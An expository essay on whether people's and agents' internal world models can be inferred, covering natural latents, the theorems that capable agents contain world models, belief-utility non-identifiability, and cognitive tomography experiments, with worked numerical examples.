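|---|---|---|---|
| Each message separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All three as one block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
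| The language once, then each yes or no | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single block is as compact as possible overall, but it is inefficient for answering a question about just one message. Only the third method is efficient for every question, and it has a separate variable for the language.

The agreement theorem concerns two agents' perfect condensations of the same givens. For any scope, each agent has a bundle made up of the latent with that scope and all the latents whose wider scopes contain it. The two bundles contain the same information, so each is a function of the other. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, some information may end up in neighbouring scopes, and recovering one agent's bundle may take a slightly larger bundle from the other.

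The two theories are mathematically close. One can turn a natural latent into a condensation by giving the latent the widest scope and storing what remains of each given variable separately, though this roughly doubles the error. Conversely, if the only information the given variables share is common to all of them, the shared latent of a good condensation is a natural latent.

The two results make different assumptions, however. The natural latents result lets Bob use any mediator, even a wasteful one, but its guarantee covers only Alice's variable. Condensation requires both agents to organise their information efficiently, but its theorem covers all their shared variables in both directions. People are probably not this efficient. Condensation considers only the effort of looking information up and ignores the effort of reasoning with it, which surely affects which variables are useful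 to a brain. Some sets of givens also have no good condensation.

Perfect condensation also requires something much like redundancy, since each given on its own must determine every latent whose scope includes it. Follow-up work since 2025 has studied a weaker condition, under which a latent need only be recoverable from any sufficiently large share of its givens. This allows for variables like the bias of a die, which can be inferred only from many rolls. The expected theorem is also weaker. Unless the scopes are clearly separated, each of Alice's latents would correspond to a few of Bob's together rather than to just one.

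### Is happiness natural?

The redundancy condition is hard to meet for the variables people care about. In model A, Ruth's uncertainty about whether Tom is happy is 0.88 bits before dinner, and seeing whether he smiles reduces it to 0.77 bits on average. In model B, it falls from 0.97 to 0.78. Redundancy would require each clue, taken alone, to reduce it almost to zero. The two models disagree about Tom's happiness, which is consistent with the theorem because neither model's latent is natural over his smiles and messages.

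Larger parts help. If Tom stayed in one mood for a month and Ruth had dinner with him 30 times, she would have only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty left under model A. A weaker condition would also help. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* contrasts the requirement that any single part be enough with an earlier requirement that all the parts but one give about as much information as all of them. Thirty dinners in one mood easily meet the earlier requirement, since the thirtieth adds very little to the other 29, but that requirement gives much weaker bounds on how far two agents' latents can differ.

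But a month of dinners reveals a lasting mood, and Ruth also cares whether Tom is happy tonight. Mediation is also a problem. Tom's smiles in March and April may be related partly because he is polite in both months. In that case, the two months share how readily he smiles, which mixes his mood with his politeness. Ruth could reduce this problem by pairing his smiles with his sleep, which politeness presumably does not affect. Whether happiness counts as natural therefore depends on how she divides her observations. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have some division in common, but two people who attend to different things about Tom may not have one.

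People care about some variables that don't affect anything they observe, such as whether their name really is on the spacecraft plaque in Wentworth's example. A natural latent has to be a function of each observable, so these variables cannot be natural latents over what the person observes.

### When the predictions differ

Alice and Bob also have to assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. They can disagree about the rest of the world, but we can't expect two people to agree exactly even about the two parts in question. For example, Ruth might expect Tom to smile at 68% of dinners while his sister expects 75%.

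Nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly equal latents, which *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* identifies as a weakness of the theory. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 1,000 coin flips. Alice is sure that the second string is a copy of the first. Bob thinks the strings are almost certainly unrelated, but gives Alice's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole 1,000-bit string. For Bob, a constant is very nearly natural, because he expects the strings to have nothing in common.

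Alice's latent contains everything and Bob's contains nothing, yet their models are close by one standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average number of extra bits Bob would need to encode the data if Alice were right. It is at most 50 bits here, and that bound would hold even if the strings were a million flips long.

Critics in the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that this matters much in practice. One questioned whether two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this particular way. Another was not sure that natural latents should survive small updates. This objection has some merit, since a single well-chosen experiment can decide between two theories and rightly change the concepts a scientist uses. The post's defenders replied, correctly, that close agreement in predictions is still not enough to determine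 the latents. The theorems can't be used to work out how often people's disagreements are of the harmful kind, which is an empirical question. A variant of the theory that uses program lengths instead of probabilities tolerates approximate agreement better.

### Learning a word from a few examples

Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts converge in practice. Their first evidence is that people can talk to each other. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples. If a baby started with a million equally likely meanings for a word and each example ruled out half of those remaining, three examples would still leave 125,000. Almost all the narrowing must therefore happen before the baby hears the word, and the remaining candidates must include roughly what adults mean by it. They cite no study of word learning, but the argument relies only on the uncontroversial fact that children learn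 many words quickly. They also point to signs that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations.

One proposed explanation is that a natural latent, where one exists, is useful to many kinds of mind. It is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so a mind with limited capacity has reason to use it when predicting one observable from the other. It is also the largest variable that each observable determines on its own, so a mind that cannot rely on any single input has reason to track it. This explanation is an intuition, not a theorem.

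Fast word learning is good evidence that a child and an adult start with similar candidate meanings. It is weaker evidence that natural latents are the reason, because humans also inherit similar brains, and a shared bias towards certain concepts would produce the same result whether or not those concepts were natural in the mathematical sense. An AI would not necessarily share that bias.

People can also converse successfully without sharing a latent variable. Tom's sister and Ruth can both learn the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a child laughing at a party, and use it for years without misunderstanding each other. They may still disagree about whether Tom is happy on an ordinary evening when he is quiet and says he is fine.

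## What do choices reveal about the chooser's world model?

People's choices might reveal differences that don't show up in conversation. The outsider who could not choose between models A and B knew when Ruth phoned Tom, but not how confident she had to be that he was happy to decide not to phone. Suppose the outsider now learns that Ruth phones whenever her confidence is below 70%. This rules out model B, in which she is never more than 56% confident and would phone every day, which she doesn't.

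We can infer what someone believes from their choices if we already know what they want. Two recent theorems show how much we can infer this way about agents, meaning people or machines that choose actions to achieve something.

### Finding where a choice switches

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the method behind the first theorem with an agent that chooses between two treatments. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a doctor treats simulated patients and wants to cure as many as possible. Each patient has either strain 0 or strain 1 of a disease, and she can't tell which. She believes that treatment A cures 90% of patients with strain 1 and 20% of those with strain 0, while treatment B cures 40% of those with strain 1 and 60% of those with strain 0.

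An experimenter sets the share α of patients who have strain 1 and tells the doctor α. She expects A to cure a fraction 0.2 + 0.7α of the patients and B to cure 0.6 − 0.2α. These are equal at α ≈ 0.44, so she prescribes B below that point and A above it.

The experimenter sees only the probability of strain 1 at which the doctor switches treatments, which gives one equation about her beliefs. A's advantage in strain 1 must be (1 − 0.444)/0.444, or about 1.25, times B's advantage in strain 0. Her believed advantages, 0.5 and 0.4, fit this equation. But a more pessimistic doctor would switch at the same point if she thought A cures 60% of strain 1 cases and 10% of strain 0 cases, while B cures 10% and 50%.

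Other experiments supply the missing equations. Suppose the experimenter can also decide whether a treatment will work. With probability q, the patient has strain 1 and B is useless. Otherwise, B is certain to work and A is useless. The doctor should prescribe A if 0.9q is greater than 1 − q, so she switches at q = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526. The experimenter doesn't know the 0.9, but can calculate it as (1 − q)/q, using the value of q at which she switches.

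*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turned this into a general procedure. The agent makes one decision, and a known utility function scores the result. The decision must not change the facts that the score depends on. For the doctor, these facts are the patient's strain and whether each treatment would work on this patient, and her prescription doesn't change them.

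The experimenter can apply any local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, such as a constant or the opposite value. The experimenter can also hide information from the agent and choose between interventions at random with stated probabilities. The agent knows which intervention applies but gets no practice under it. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable.

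Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent has zero regret under all these interventions, its decisions determine the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility, and the causal links between them. To find the links, the experimenter fixes every variable except one and uses switch points to work out that variable's probabilities, then alters one of the fixed variables and checks whether those probabilities change. If the doctor's implied chance that A works falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the strain changes, the strain affects whether A works. The agent doesn't need to observe any of these variables, so a single visible decision can reveal the causal relations among hidden ones.

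It makes sense that the model has to be causal. Levine gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. It works only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. To keep succeeding after every such rewiring, an agent would need to know what each mechanism does. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under any of these interventions.

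The theorem covers "almost all" environments in which the best decision depends on the circumstances, and the exceptions are exact coincidences. For example, a variable might change the spread of some quantity without changing its average. If an agent cares only about the average, its choices would never reveal what it knows about that variable.

If the agent's regret is at most δ, the errors in the model grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. Suppose the doctor may fall short of the best possible cure rate by up to 0.1. Close to the switch point, either treatment is within that margin, so she might switch anywhere between q = 0.474 and q = 0.579. The experimenter would then estimate her 0.9 as anything from 0.73 to 1. Repeating the question wouldn't help if she always made the same mistake.

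### Goals with many steps

The second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

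Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. An observer asks it to push ten times, with the door shut again after each success, and accepts either of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one of them with its first action. The door opens at most twice with probability 38% and at most three times with probability 65%, so a competent robot switches from the second result to the first when r rises from 2 to 3. The observer can infer from this switch that the true probability is between about 26% and 35%. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to between 29.6% and 30.6%.

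For agents that make mistakes, the theorem gives a looser bound. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy, meaning the rule by which it picks actions, then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the door example, the choices of an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one reveal the 30% figure to within 9.2 percentage points with 101 sub-goals, and to within 0.92 points with 10,001. Richens and colleagues point out that the relative error can still be large for rare events, which an imperfect agent may never have had to learn about.

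An agent whose goals all concern the next step reveals none of these probabilities, because to choose well it only needs to know which action gives the best odds, not what the odds are. But in a long sequence of sub-goals, the odds themselves affect which plan is better.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low and fell roughly as 1/√n. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the probabilities, at least in small environments.

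Varying an agent's goals reveals less about causes than varying its environment does. If Tom's sleep and mood change together from one day to the next, an agent can plan just as well without knowing which affects the other on a given day. It needs to know this only if someone might intervene on one of them.

### What this would take with a person

Both theorems were designed to show that a capable agent must have learned how its environment really works, not to recover a person's beliefs. The model they recover is therefore the true one. If Ruth is wrong about Tom, her decisions have high regret, and we can learn little about her from the theorems.

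Richens and colleagues suggest a version that would suit Ruth better, in which the agent must choose nearly as well as possible according to its own world model rather than succeed in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently on it, whereas the original theorem proves that the agent has one.

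The range of conditions is another obstacle. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who has to make good decisions immediately after moving to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. People can handle some changes like this, but nobody can handle every possible intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to reveal part of its causal model, which seems likely, although they did not prove it.

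The second theorem also requires the agent to see the full state of its environment. This excludes the variables that matter most here, such as Tom's feelings, which Ruth can't see. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables to be equally flexible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to such cases. The first theorem covers hidden variables but excludes decisions that change the facts being scored, such as a phone call from Ruth that cheers Tom up. Richens and Everitt thought this restriction mainly simplified the proof, and later work cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims to remove it.

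Even if all the conditions held, the recovered model might not exist anywhere inside the agent. A huge table listing the best action for every situation and goal would pass every test, and an observer could work out the transition probabilities from it, although the table contains no probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. The experimenter also chooses the model's variables, which may not be the ones the agent uses.

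### When nobody knows what the chooser wants

The experimenter knew that the doctor wanted cures, but the outsider has to work out what Ruth wants as well as what she believes. Suppose she is indifferent between winning £10 if Tom is happy tonight and winning £10 if he is not. She might think the chances are even. Or she might be 80% sure that he is happy but value money four times as much when he is not, because she would spend it on cheering him up.

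| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability that Tom is happy | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Her probability that he is not | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of £1 to her if he is happy | 1 | 0.25 |
| Value of £1 to her if he is not | 1 | 1 |
| Probability × value, if he is happy | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability × value, if he is not | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Ruth's choices depend only on the products in the last two rows. Each product in account 1 is 2.5 times the matching product in account 2, and multiplying all the products by the same number doesn't change which bet is best. So the two accounts predict the same choices among bets on Tom's mood, whatever the prizes.

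In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms of consistency, they choose as if they were maximising expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one utility function. This doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. For Ruth, only account 1 fits that assumption, since it makes a pound worth the same in both states. The theorem relies on the assumption even if it is false, so it would return a probability of 50% whichever account was true.

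The economist Robert Aumann made this objection to Savage in 1971, using the example of a man who bets on whether his seriously ill wife will survive. Money would mean much less to him if she died, so his bets exaggerate his confidence that she will live. One reply is to count £10 with Tom happy and £10 with Tom unhappy as different prizes. But Savage's theorem requires every prize to be available in every state, and nobody can give Ruth "£10 with Tom happy" on a night when he is unhappy. She could still imagine the offer and say what she would choose, but then the evidence would come from her statements rather than her choices.

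Measuring her utilities separately in each state doesn't help either. The classical method is to offer someone lotteries with known odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that consistent choices between lotteries determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. If the outsider measures one utility function for nights when Tom is happy and another for nights when he isn't, these measurements don't determine the size of one unit relative to the other. The factor of four in account 2 could be entirely a difference in units.

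An intervention could distinguish the two accounts. If an experimenter could set the probability that Tom is happy, and Ruth accepted that probability, she would be indifferent between the two £10 bets at 50% under account 1 and at 80% under account 2. The experimenter would then know how she values money in each state and could infer her beliefs from her ordinary bets. Nobody can set the probability of Tom's mood, but Ruth could consider an imaginary friend whose probability of being happy is known. This would work if she cared about that friend as she does about Tom.

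Another problem with bets about happiness is that someone has to decide who won. If Tom counts as happy when he smiles, Ruth is betting on whether he smiles, which can differ from whether he is happy.

So far we have assumed that Ruth pursues what she wants sensibly. Without that assumption, we can infer even less from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which specifies what they want, plus a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They proved that any reward function fits any behavior if we pair it with a suitable planner. Ruth may phone Tom because she wants him happy and plans well, or because she wants him miserable and plans as badly as possible. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, since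 a program for it needs to be barely longer than a program for the first. An explanation in which Ruth wants nothing and phones by a fixed rule is close to the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which we can't get from observation. More data of the same kind would not help, because their result already assumes that the observer knows the person's behavior perfectly and knows how the environment works.

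### Learning a player's mistaken physics

Researchers who want to learn beliefs from real behavior therefore have to assume some of the answer. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who choose poor actions because they misunderstand how their actions affect the world. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so a player may steer a spacecraft in a way that would work well under the physics they imagine but not under the real physics.

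The method assumes that the player's actions are nearly optimal under an internal model T, which gives the probabilities of the next state after each action. The value of an action, Q, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged using T's probabilities for the next state. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, so an action worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. Using tasks with known rewards, an algorithm searches for the T that makes the observed actions most probable.

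With only one task, many internal models fit a player's behavior equally well. If the task is to reach a target, any action is consistent with a player who expects every action to lead there. To reduce this problem, Reddy and colleagues used several tasks with different targets, so that a single internal model had to explain the behavior in all of them. They also restricted the internal model to outcomes that some available action could produce, so that a player's error amounts to mistaking the effect of one action for that of another.

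Reddy and colleagues tested the method in simulations, where they knew the true internal model. The method recovered it accurately, and both of these measures improved the accuracy. They also simulated users with mistaken beliefs and tried to learn what those users wanted. A standard algorithm that assumed correct beliefs learned the wrong rewards, but the same algorithm did well when it used the recovered internal model.

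In one experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The internal model recovered from their play explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. A program then used this model to assist the players. It worked out where a player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would really take it there.

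This is good evidence that the method predicts players better and is useful for helping them. It is weaker evidence that the players had the recovered model in their heads, because there was no independent record of their beliefs to compare it with. For example, a player who presses the wrong button because of slow reactions could look like one who is mistaken about what the button does.

The method also relies on knowing the real physics and assumes that the player's internal model stays the same throughout. It could in principle work without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct internal model too hard to learn. A game designer can tell players what to aim for, but nobody has set the rewards in a friendship like Ruth's with Tom.

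### How many choices would it take?

The theorems assume that an experimenter can query the agent's policy exactly and as often as necessary, but people make a limited number of choices and are not always consistent. If the doctor were perfectly consistent, each question could halve the range of possible switch points. Seven questions would narrow q to a range of 1/128, and her 0.9 to a range of about three percentage points.

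Richens and Everitt's own algorithm instead draws values of q at random and estimates the switch point from how often the agent chooses each option. After 100 draws, the estimated switch point would typically be off by about 0.05, which would put the estimate of the doctor's 0.9 off by about 0.18. Reducing the error of 0.18 to 0.018 would take 10,000 draws.

The number of switch points also grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables require 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 probabilities, one for each variable under each setting of the other nine. At seven questions per probability, even a perfectly consistent agent would have to make about 36,000 choices. Fewer choices would be enough if most variables had only a few direct causes and the experimenter knew which ones.

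Levine lists the general question as an open problem. It assumes binary variables, a known utility, and an agent whose regret is at most δ under every local intervention. Each experiment returns one action sampled from the agent's policy, not the policy's exact probabilities. The problem is to prove how many experiments are enough to recover the causal links and estimate every probability to within an error η, and how that number depends on δ. Levine suggests starting with two variables, which have only four such probabilities. One can then calculate exactly which models are consistent with the agent's behavior, and measure how much accuracy the procedure loses by estimating the switch points from samples.

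## Can one person's internal model be read from a task?

Real people and animals can't supply tens of thousands of perfectly consistent choices, so researchers who study them use much smaller worlds and assume more about how beliefs turn into actions. They try to recover an internal model, the part of a world model that a person or animal uses in one task.

### Cognitive tomography

In 2013, Neil Houlsby and colleagues introduced cognitive tomography, a method that explains behavior in two parts. The internal model describes what a person expects, and the response model describes how those expectations lead to a key press, a choice or a delay. The experimenter assumes a general form for each part and works backwards from the responses. Houlsby and colleagues studied faces, using an internal model with two latent dimensions that did not change over time.

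*Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models* (Török, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to people learning something new. In the task, a dog's head appeared in one of four circles on a screen, and the participant pressed the matching key as quickly as possible. Every other position followed a fixed order, such as 2, 4, 3, 1, and the positions in between were random. Twenty-five students did this on eight days, usually a week apart, with 25 blocks of 85 trials a day, or 17,000 trials each. Nobody told them about the order, and none had worked it out by the end.

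The latent variable here is the point the sequence has reached, including whether the current trial is random. One stimulus isn't enough to reveal it. Török and colleagues represented each person's internal model as an infinite hidden Markov model, which is a hidden Markov model with no fixed number of states. After every stimulus, the person updates a belief about the current state and uses it to give each possible next position a probability. The response model then converts probability into speed:

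response time = (θ₀ − log p) / r

Here p is the probability the person gave to the position that came up, θ₀ is a constant, and r is a rate that varies randomly from trial to trial. The person responds faster to expected positions.

Suppose someone knows the order 2, 4, 3, 1 but has lost track of which trials are random, and has just seen position 2 and then position 3. There is a 50% chance that the 2 belonged to the order, in which case 4 must come next. Otherwise, the next position is random. The person therefore gives position 4 a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%, and each of the others 12.5%. With made-up values of 6 for θ₀ and 0.02 per millisecond for r, the formula predicts a response in 324 milliseconds if position 4 appears and 404 milliseconds if any other position does.

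The fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Take the response times from ten consecutive blocks in the second half of a session. Leave out errors, the five random warm-up trials in each block and responses faster than 180 milliseconds, but keep all the stimuli, because the person saw them.
2. Search for hidden states, transition probabilities and response settings that make these times probable, with a prior that discourages unnecessary states. This gives a sample of plausible models, not a single best one.
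3. Run each of these models through the stimuli of other blocks from the same session, updating its belief after every stimulus, and convert its probabilities into response times.
4. Average the predictions and compare them with the person's actual times.

Török and colleagues assumed that a person's internal model stayed the same within a session but could change between sessions. For their example participant, the predictions explained 28.4% of the variance in single-trial response times. Averaging over trials at the same point in the sequence gave much better predictions.

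They compared the fitted models with an ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible inferences from the true rules of the sequence. On day 1, the ideal observer explained none of the variance, while a simpler model, which predicts each position only from the one before, explained 6.8% on average. In this task, neighbouring positions carry no information about each other, because one of the two is always random. So people seem to have started by wrongly expecting each position to depend on the last. By day 8, some people's models were close to the true one, but at least one person still expected this dependence.

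On day 8, the fitted model also predicted response times better than the ideal observer for 24 of the 25 people. Török and colleagues tested it on blocks they had not used for fitting, so its advantage did not come simply from fitting noise. But a flexible model fitted to each person could also pick up lasting features of their responses that are unrelated to their beliefs. For example, some pairs of key presses may be easier than others, which would look like an expectation that one position follows another.

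### Predicting something else

One way to check this is to test whether the internal model predicts a kind of behavior that wasn't used to fit it. The experimenter keeps the internal model fixed and changes only the response model. A model of what the person expects, fitted to response times, should also predict which wrong keys they press, because someone who expects position 4 should tend to press key 4 by mistake. If the prediction succeeds, it rules out explanations that work only for response times, since those don't imply anything about which wrong key someone will press.

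Török and colleagues had fitted the models only to correct responses, so they could use errors for this test. With four positions, random ranking would put the actual next position first 25% of the time. The fitted models ranked it first on 46% of correct trials but only 17.5% of error trials, so they usually predicted a different position when people made mistakes. The ideal observer ranked the actual position first on 31.5% of error trials. The fitted models were also better at predicting which trials would be errors.

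This does not fully rule out the finger-movement explanation, because an awkward movement might be slow and error-prone. The last two sessions provide a better test. On day 9, participants practised a new sequence with the same structure. On day 10, the two sequences alternated every five blocks. The models from day 8 predicted response times better during the old sequence, and the models from day 9 predicted them better during the new one. The fingers and keys were the same throughout, so awkward movements alone can't explain the difference.

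Török and colleagues conclude that people kept both models and used whichever suited the current sequence, although how clearly they switched varied a lot. A single larger model containing both sequences, with rare transitions between them, would make the same predictions, so the test is good evidence that people retained what they learned about each sequence, but not that they stored it as two separate models.

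Székely, Török and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Transfer Learning in the Reshaping of Inductive Biases*, found that earlier practice helped people learn the new sequence faster, but only if they had begun to give up their initial mistaken expectations. A person's imperfect model also predicted what they carried over to the new sequence. This supports the view that the differences between the fitted models are real differences between people. The study is probably not an independent replication, since the participants and training schedule appear to be the same.

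A similar check is possible for richer mental content, such as visual concepts. In *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024) reconstructed people's visual concepts from what they reported seeing in images made of random features, then used the reconstructions to predict behavior in a new task.

### Probabilities or hidden states?

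Response times and errors depend on the hidden states only through the probability a person gives to each position. Two models with different hidden states but the same probabilities would therefore do equally well on all these tests.

Török and colleagues also tested the method on simulated participants whose internal models they knew. They used three internal models, each with 27 combinations of response settings, and recovered the participants' probabilities accurately. They did not check whether the method recovered the hidden states, because the fitting procedure is designed only to reproduce the probabilities.

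Some evidence suggests that people tracked more than the most recent positions. The same three positions can appear with the first and third belonging to the fixed order and the middle one random, or with the first and third random and the middle one belonging to the fixed order. These two cases differ only in the hidden state. On day 2, some people responded faster to the third position when it was random, the opposite of what the ideal observer would do. The fitted models predicted how this difference in response times varied between people, with a correlation of 0.76. However, a person could also tell the two cases apart by remembering positions from before these three, without representing the hidden state.

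### Inverse rational control

In the sequence task, a participant's actions did not affect what came next, whereas a foraging animal's actions change both what it sees and what it can eat. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, developed a method for such cases. They assume that the subject is rational but may be mistaken, so it chooses the best actions according to its own assumptions about the world.

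The task is modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world has a hidden state, which changes with probabilities that can depend on the subject's actions. Actions bring rewards or costs. The subject gets only unreliable clues about the state, but it can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and use that belief to choose actions.

In the paper's example, food appears and disappears at random inside two boxes. A colour on each box gives an ambiguous clue about whether food is there. The subject can press a button to open a box, walk to the other box, or rest in between. Pressing and walking each subtract from the subject's reward, and the subject may be wrong about how often food comes and goes or how reliable the colours are.

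The algorithm searches for the assumptions and costs that make the observed actions most probable. It starts with a guess and calculates the value of each action at each possible belief. It assumes that the subject usually picks the more valuable actions, then infers which beliefs the subject probably held at each moment. Next, it adjusts the assumptions and costs to make the actions and changes in belief more probable. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving, though the result may be only a local optimum.

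The method estimates beliefs and rewards together despite the trade-off between belief and utility. To do this, it also assumes that the value of food is fixed at 1, that costs don't depend on whether food is present, and that the subject knows the structure of the task but may be wrong about its numerical parameters.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that thought food both appeared and disappeared faster than it did. From 5,000 time steps, they approximately recovered its assumptions and costs, and their estimates of its moment-to-moment beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. The fitted agent was too optimistic about how often food appeared and how long it stayed, but it also assigned a higher cost to pressing the button. These errors partly cancelled out, and in simulation the fitted agent behaved almost exactly like the original.

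A simplified example shows how such errors can cancel. Suppose two foragers have each just emptied a box. They get no colour clues and press the button as soon as they expect enough food to make the press worthwhile.

| | Forager 1 | Forager 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that food appears, per step | 20% | 15% |
| Believed chance that food disappears, per step | 10% | 5% |
| Belief that there is food after one step | 20% | 15% |
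| Belief that there is food after two steps | 34% | 27% |
| Cost of pressing, if food is worth 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Steps before pressing | 2 | 2 |

Both foragers press after two steps, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by watching. If the experimenter raises the cost of every press by 0.2, forager 1 waits four steps and forager 2 waits five. Changing the task can therefore separate a forager's beliefs from its costs when more data from the same task would not.

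*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to continuous movement. The subject sees a "firefly" flash briefly on the ground in virtual reality and has to steer to where it was. There are no landmarks, so the subject has to estimate its own position from the apparent motion of the ground. The experimenter knows where the subject really is and how it steers, but not what it perceives.

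Kwon and colleagues first trained a neural network to steer well under any combination of assumptions and rewards within a chosen range. To fit a subject, they simulated many sequences of perceptions the subject might have had, calculated how probable the subject's steering would be under each, and adjusted the assumptions and rewards to raise that probability. With data from 500 fireflies, the method closely recovered the parameters of simulated agents.

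Both papers report tests only on simulated agents, with real animals as the intended next step. Reddy and colleagues fitted real Lunar Lander players, but their method assumed that nothing in the game was hidden. Researchers would again have no record of a real animal's true beliefs to check the estimates against, so they would have to rely on tests like those of Török and colleagues, in which a fitted model predicts behavior under new conditions.

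### Models without rationality

The two foragers behave alike partly because we assume that each acts rationally on its beliefs. Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a machine with a few internal states, each of which sets the probability of each action. The probability of moving to a given next state depends on the current state, the action and what the agent observes after acting. They fit these probabilities to behavior for different numbers of states and look for the point where adding states stops helping. They need no model of the environment or of what the agent wants.

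One of the agents Nicoletti and Celani simulated keeps a running total of the digits it sees, choosing action A when the total is even and B when it is odd. After a long sequence, the total can be in the hundreds. Their method found a machine with only three states that reproduces the agent's behavior exactly. One state is for the first, random action, and the other two record whether the total is even or odd. The machine meets the standard of observational equivalence, but it has no variable for the total, which the agent updates at every step and uses to choose its actions.

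The method was also applied to data from rats that heard clicks on both sides and got water for turning to the side with more clicks. A machine with four states, two for listening and two for choosing, came close to the rats' performance, and a fifth state improved the fit. In the four-state version, each click on one side has about a 21% chance of switching the rat's current preference to that side, so the probability of turning right depends on a running average of the clicks that gives recent ones more weight. A click followed by ten others has about 9% of the weight of the last one.

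A rat could also produce the same choices by keeping the running average as a continuous quantity and turning right with a probability set by that quantity. Since the rat makes only one choice per trial, its choices can't show whether it has a graded estimate or a simple preference that switches at random. The fitted machine describes well how the rats weigh evidence, but it doesn't establish what they represent.

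In another experiment, mice chose repeatedly between two water ports. One port paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with a 2% chance after each trial that these rates would swap. A machine with four states reproduced how often the mice chose the better port and how quickly they switched. Its states form a line from strongly preferring the left port to strongly preferring the right. Rewards move the mouse towards the ends of the line, and failures move it towards the middle. The mouse's position on the line resembles a rough belief about which port is better. But the method fits only behavior, so calling the states beliefs requires a further argument.

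### Structural and practical identifiability

More data might have corrected the errors Wu and colleagues found, but it would not show whether the counting agent kept a total. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of problem. Structural identifiability is ordinary identifiability, judged by the behavior a model predicts under every intervention the experiment allows. Practical identifiability is whether a realistic amount of noisy data determines the model's parameters well enough to be useful.

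Structural identifiability therefore depends on the experiment as well as the models. In the simplified example, the experimenter cannot tell the two foragers apart at the original cost of pressing, but can by raising that cost. Cipresso also recommends testing a model under interventions that were not used to fit it, because a model can match the original data without capturing what produced them.

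In one of Nicoletti and Celani's own examples, a simulated organism follows a chemical trail. Several machines with differently mixed internal states produce exactly the same behavior, so no amount of behavioral data can tell them apart. They argue that this is not a defect, since each machine describes the organism's strategy equally well. That is reasonable if we only want to know the strategy, but the ambiguity keeps us from identifying which variables the organism uses, as rotation does in factor analysis.

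Practical identifiability is also a concern for cognitive tomography. A model with eight hidden states, the number needed for the true sequence, has 104 entries in its transition and observation tables. Török and colleagues fitted such models to fewer than 800 response times per session. The prior helps by discouraging extra states, but with so little data it also affects which model the method recovers.

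### Small worlds and strong assumptions

All these worlds are tiny. The sequence task has four positions and a repeating pattern of eight trials, the foraging task has two boxes, and the mice had two ports. The experimenter also knows the true rules of each one. Ruth's model of Tom covers his mood, health, work and friendships, and nobody has a correct version to compare it with.

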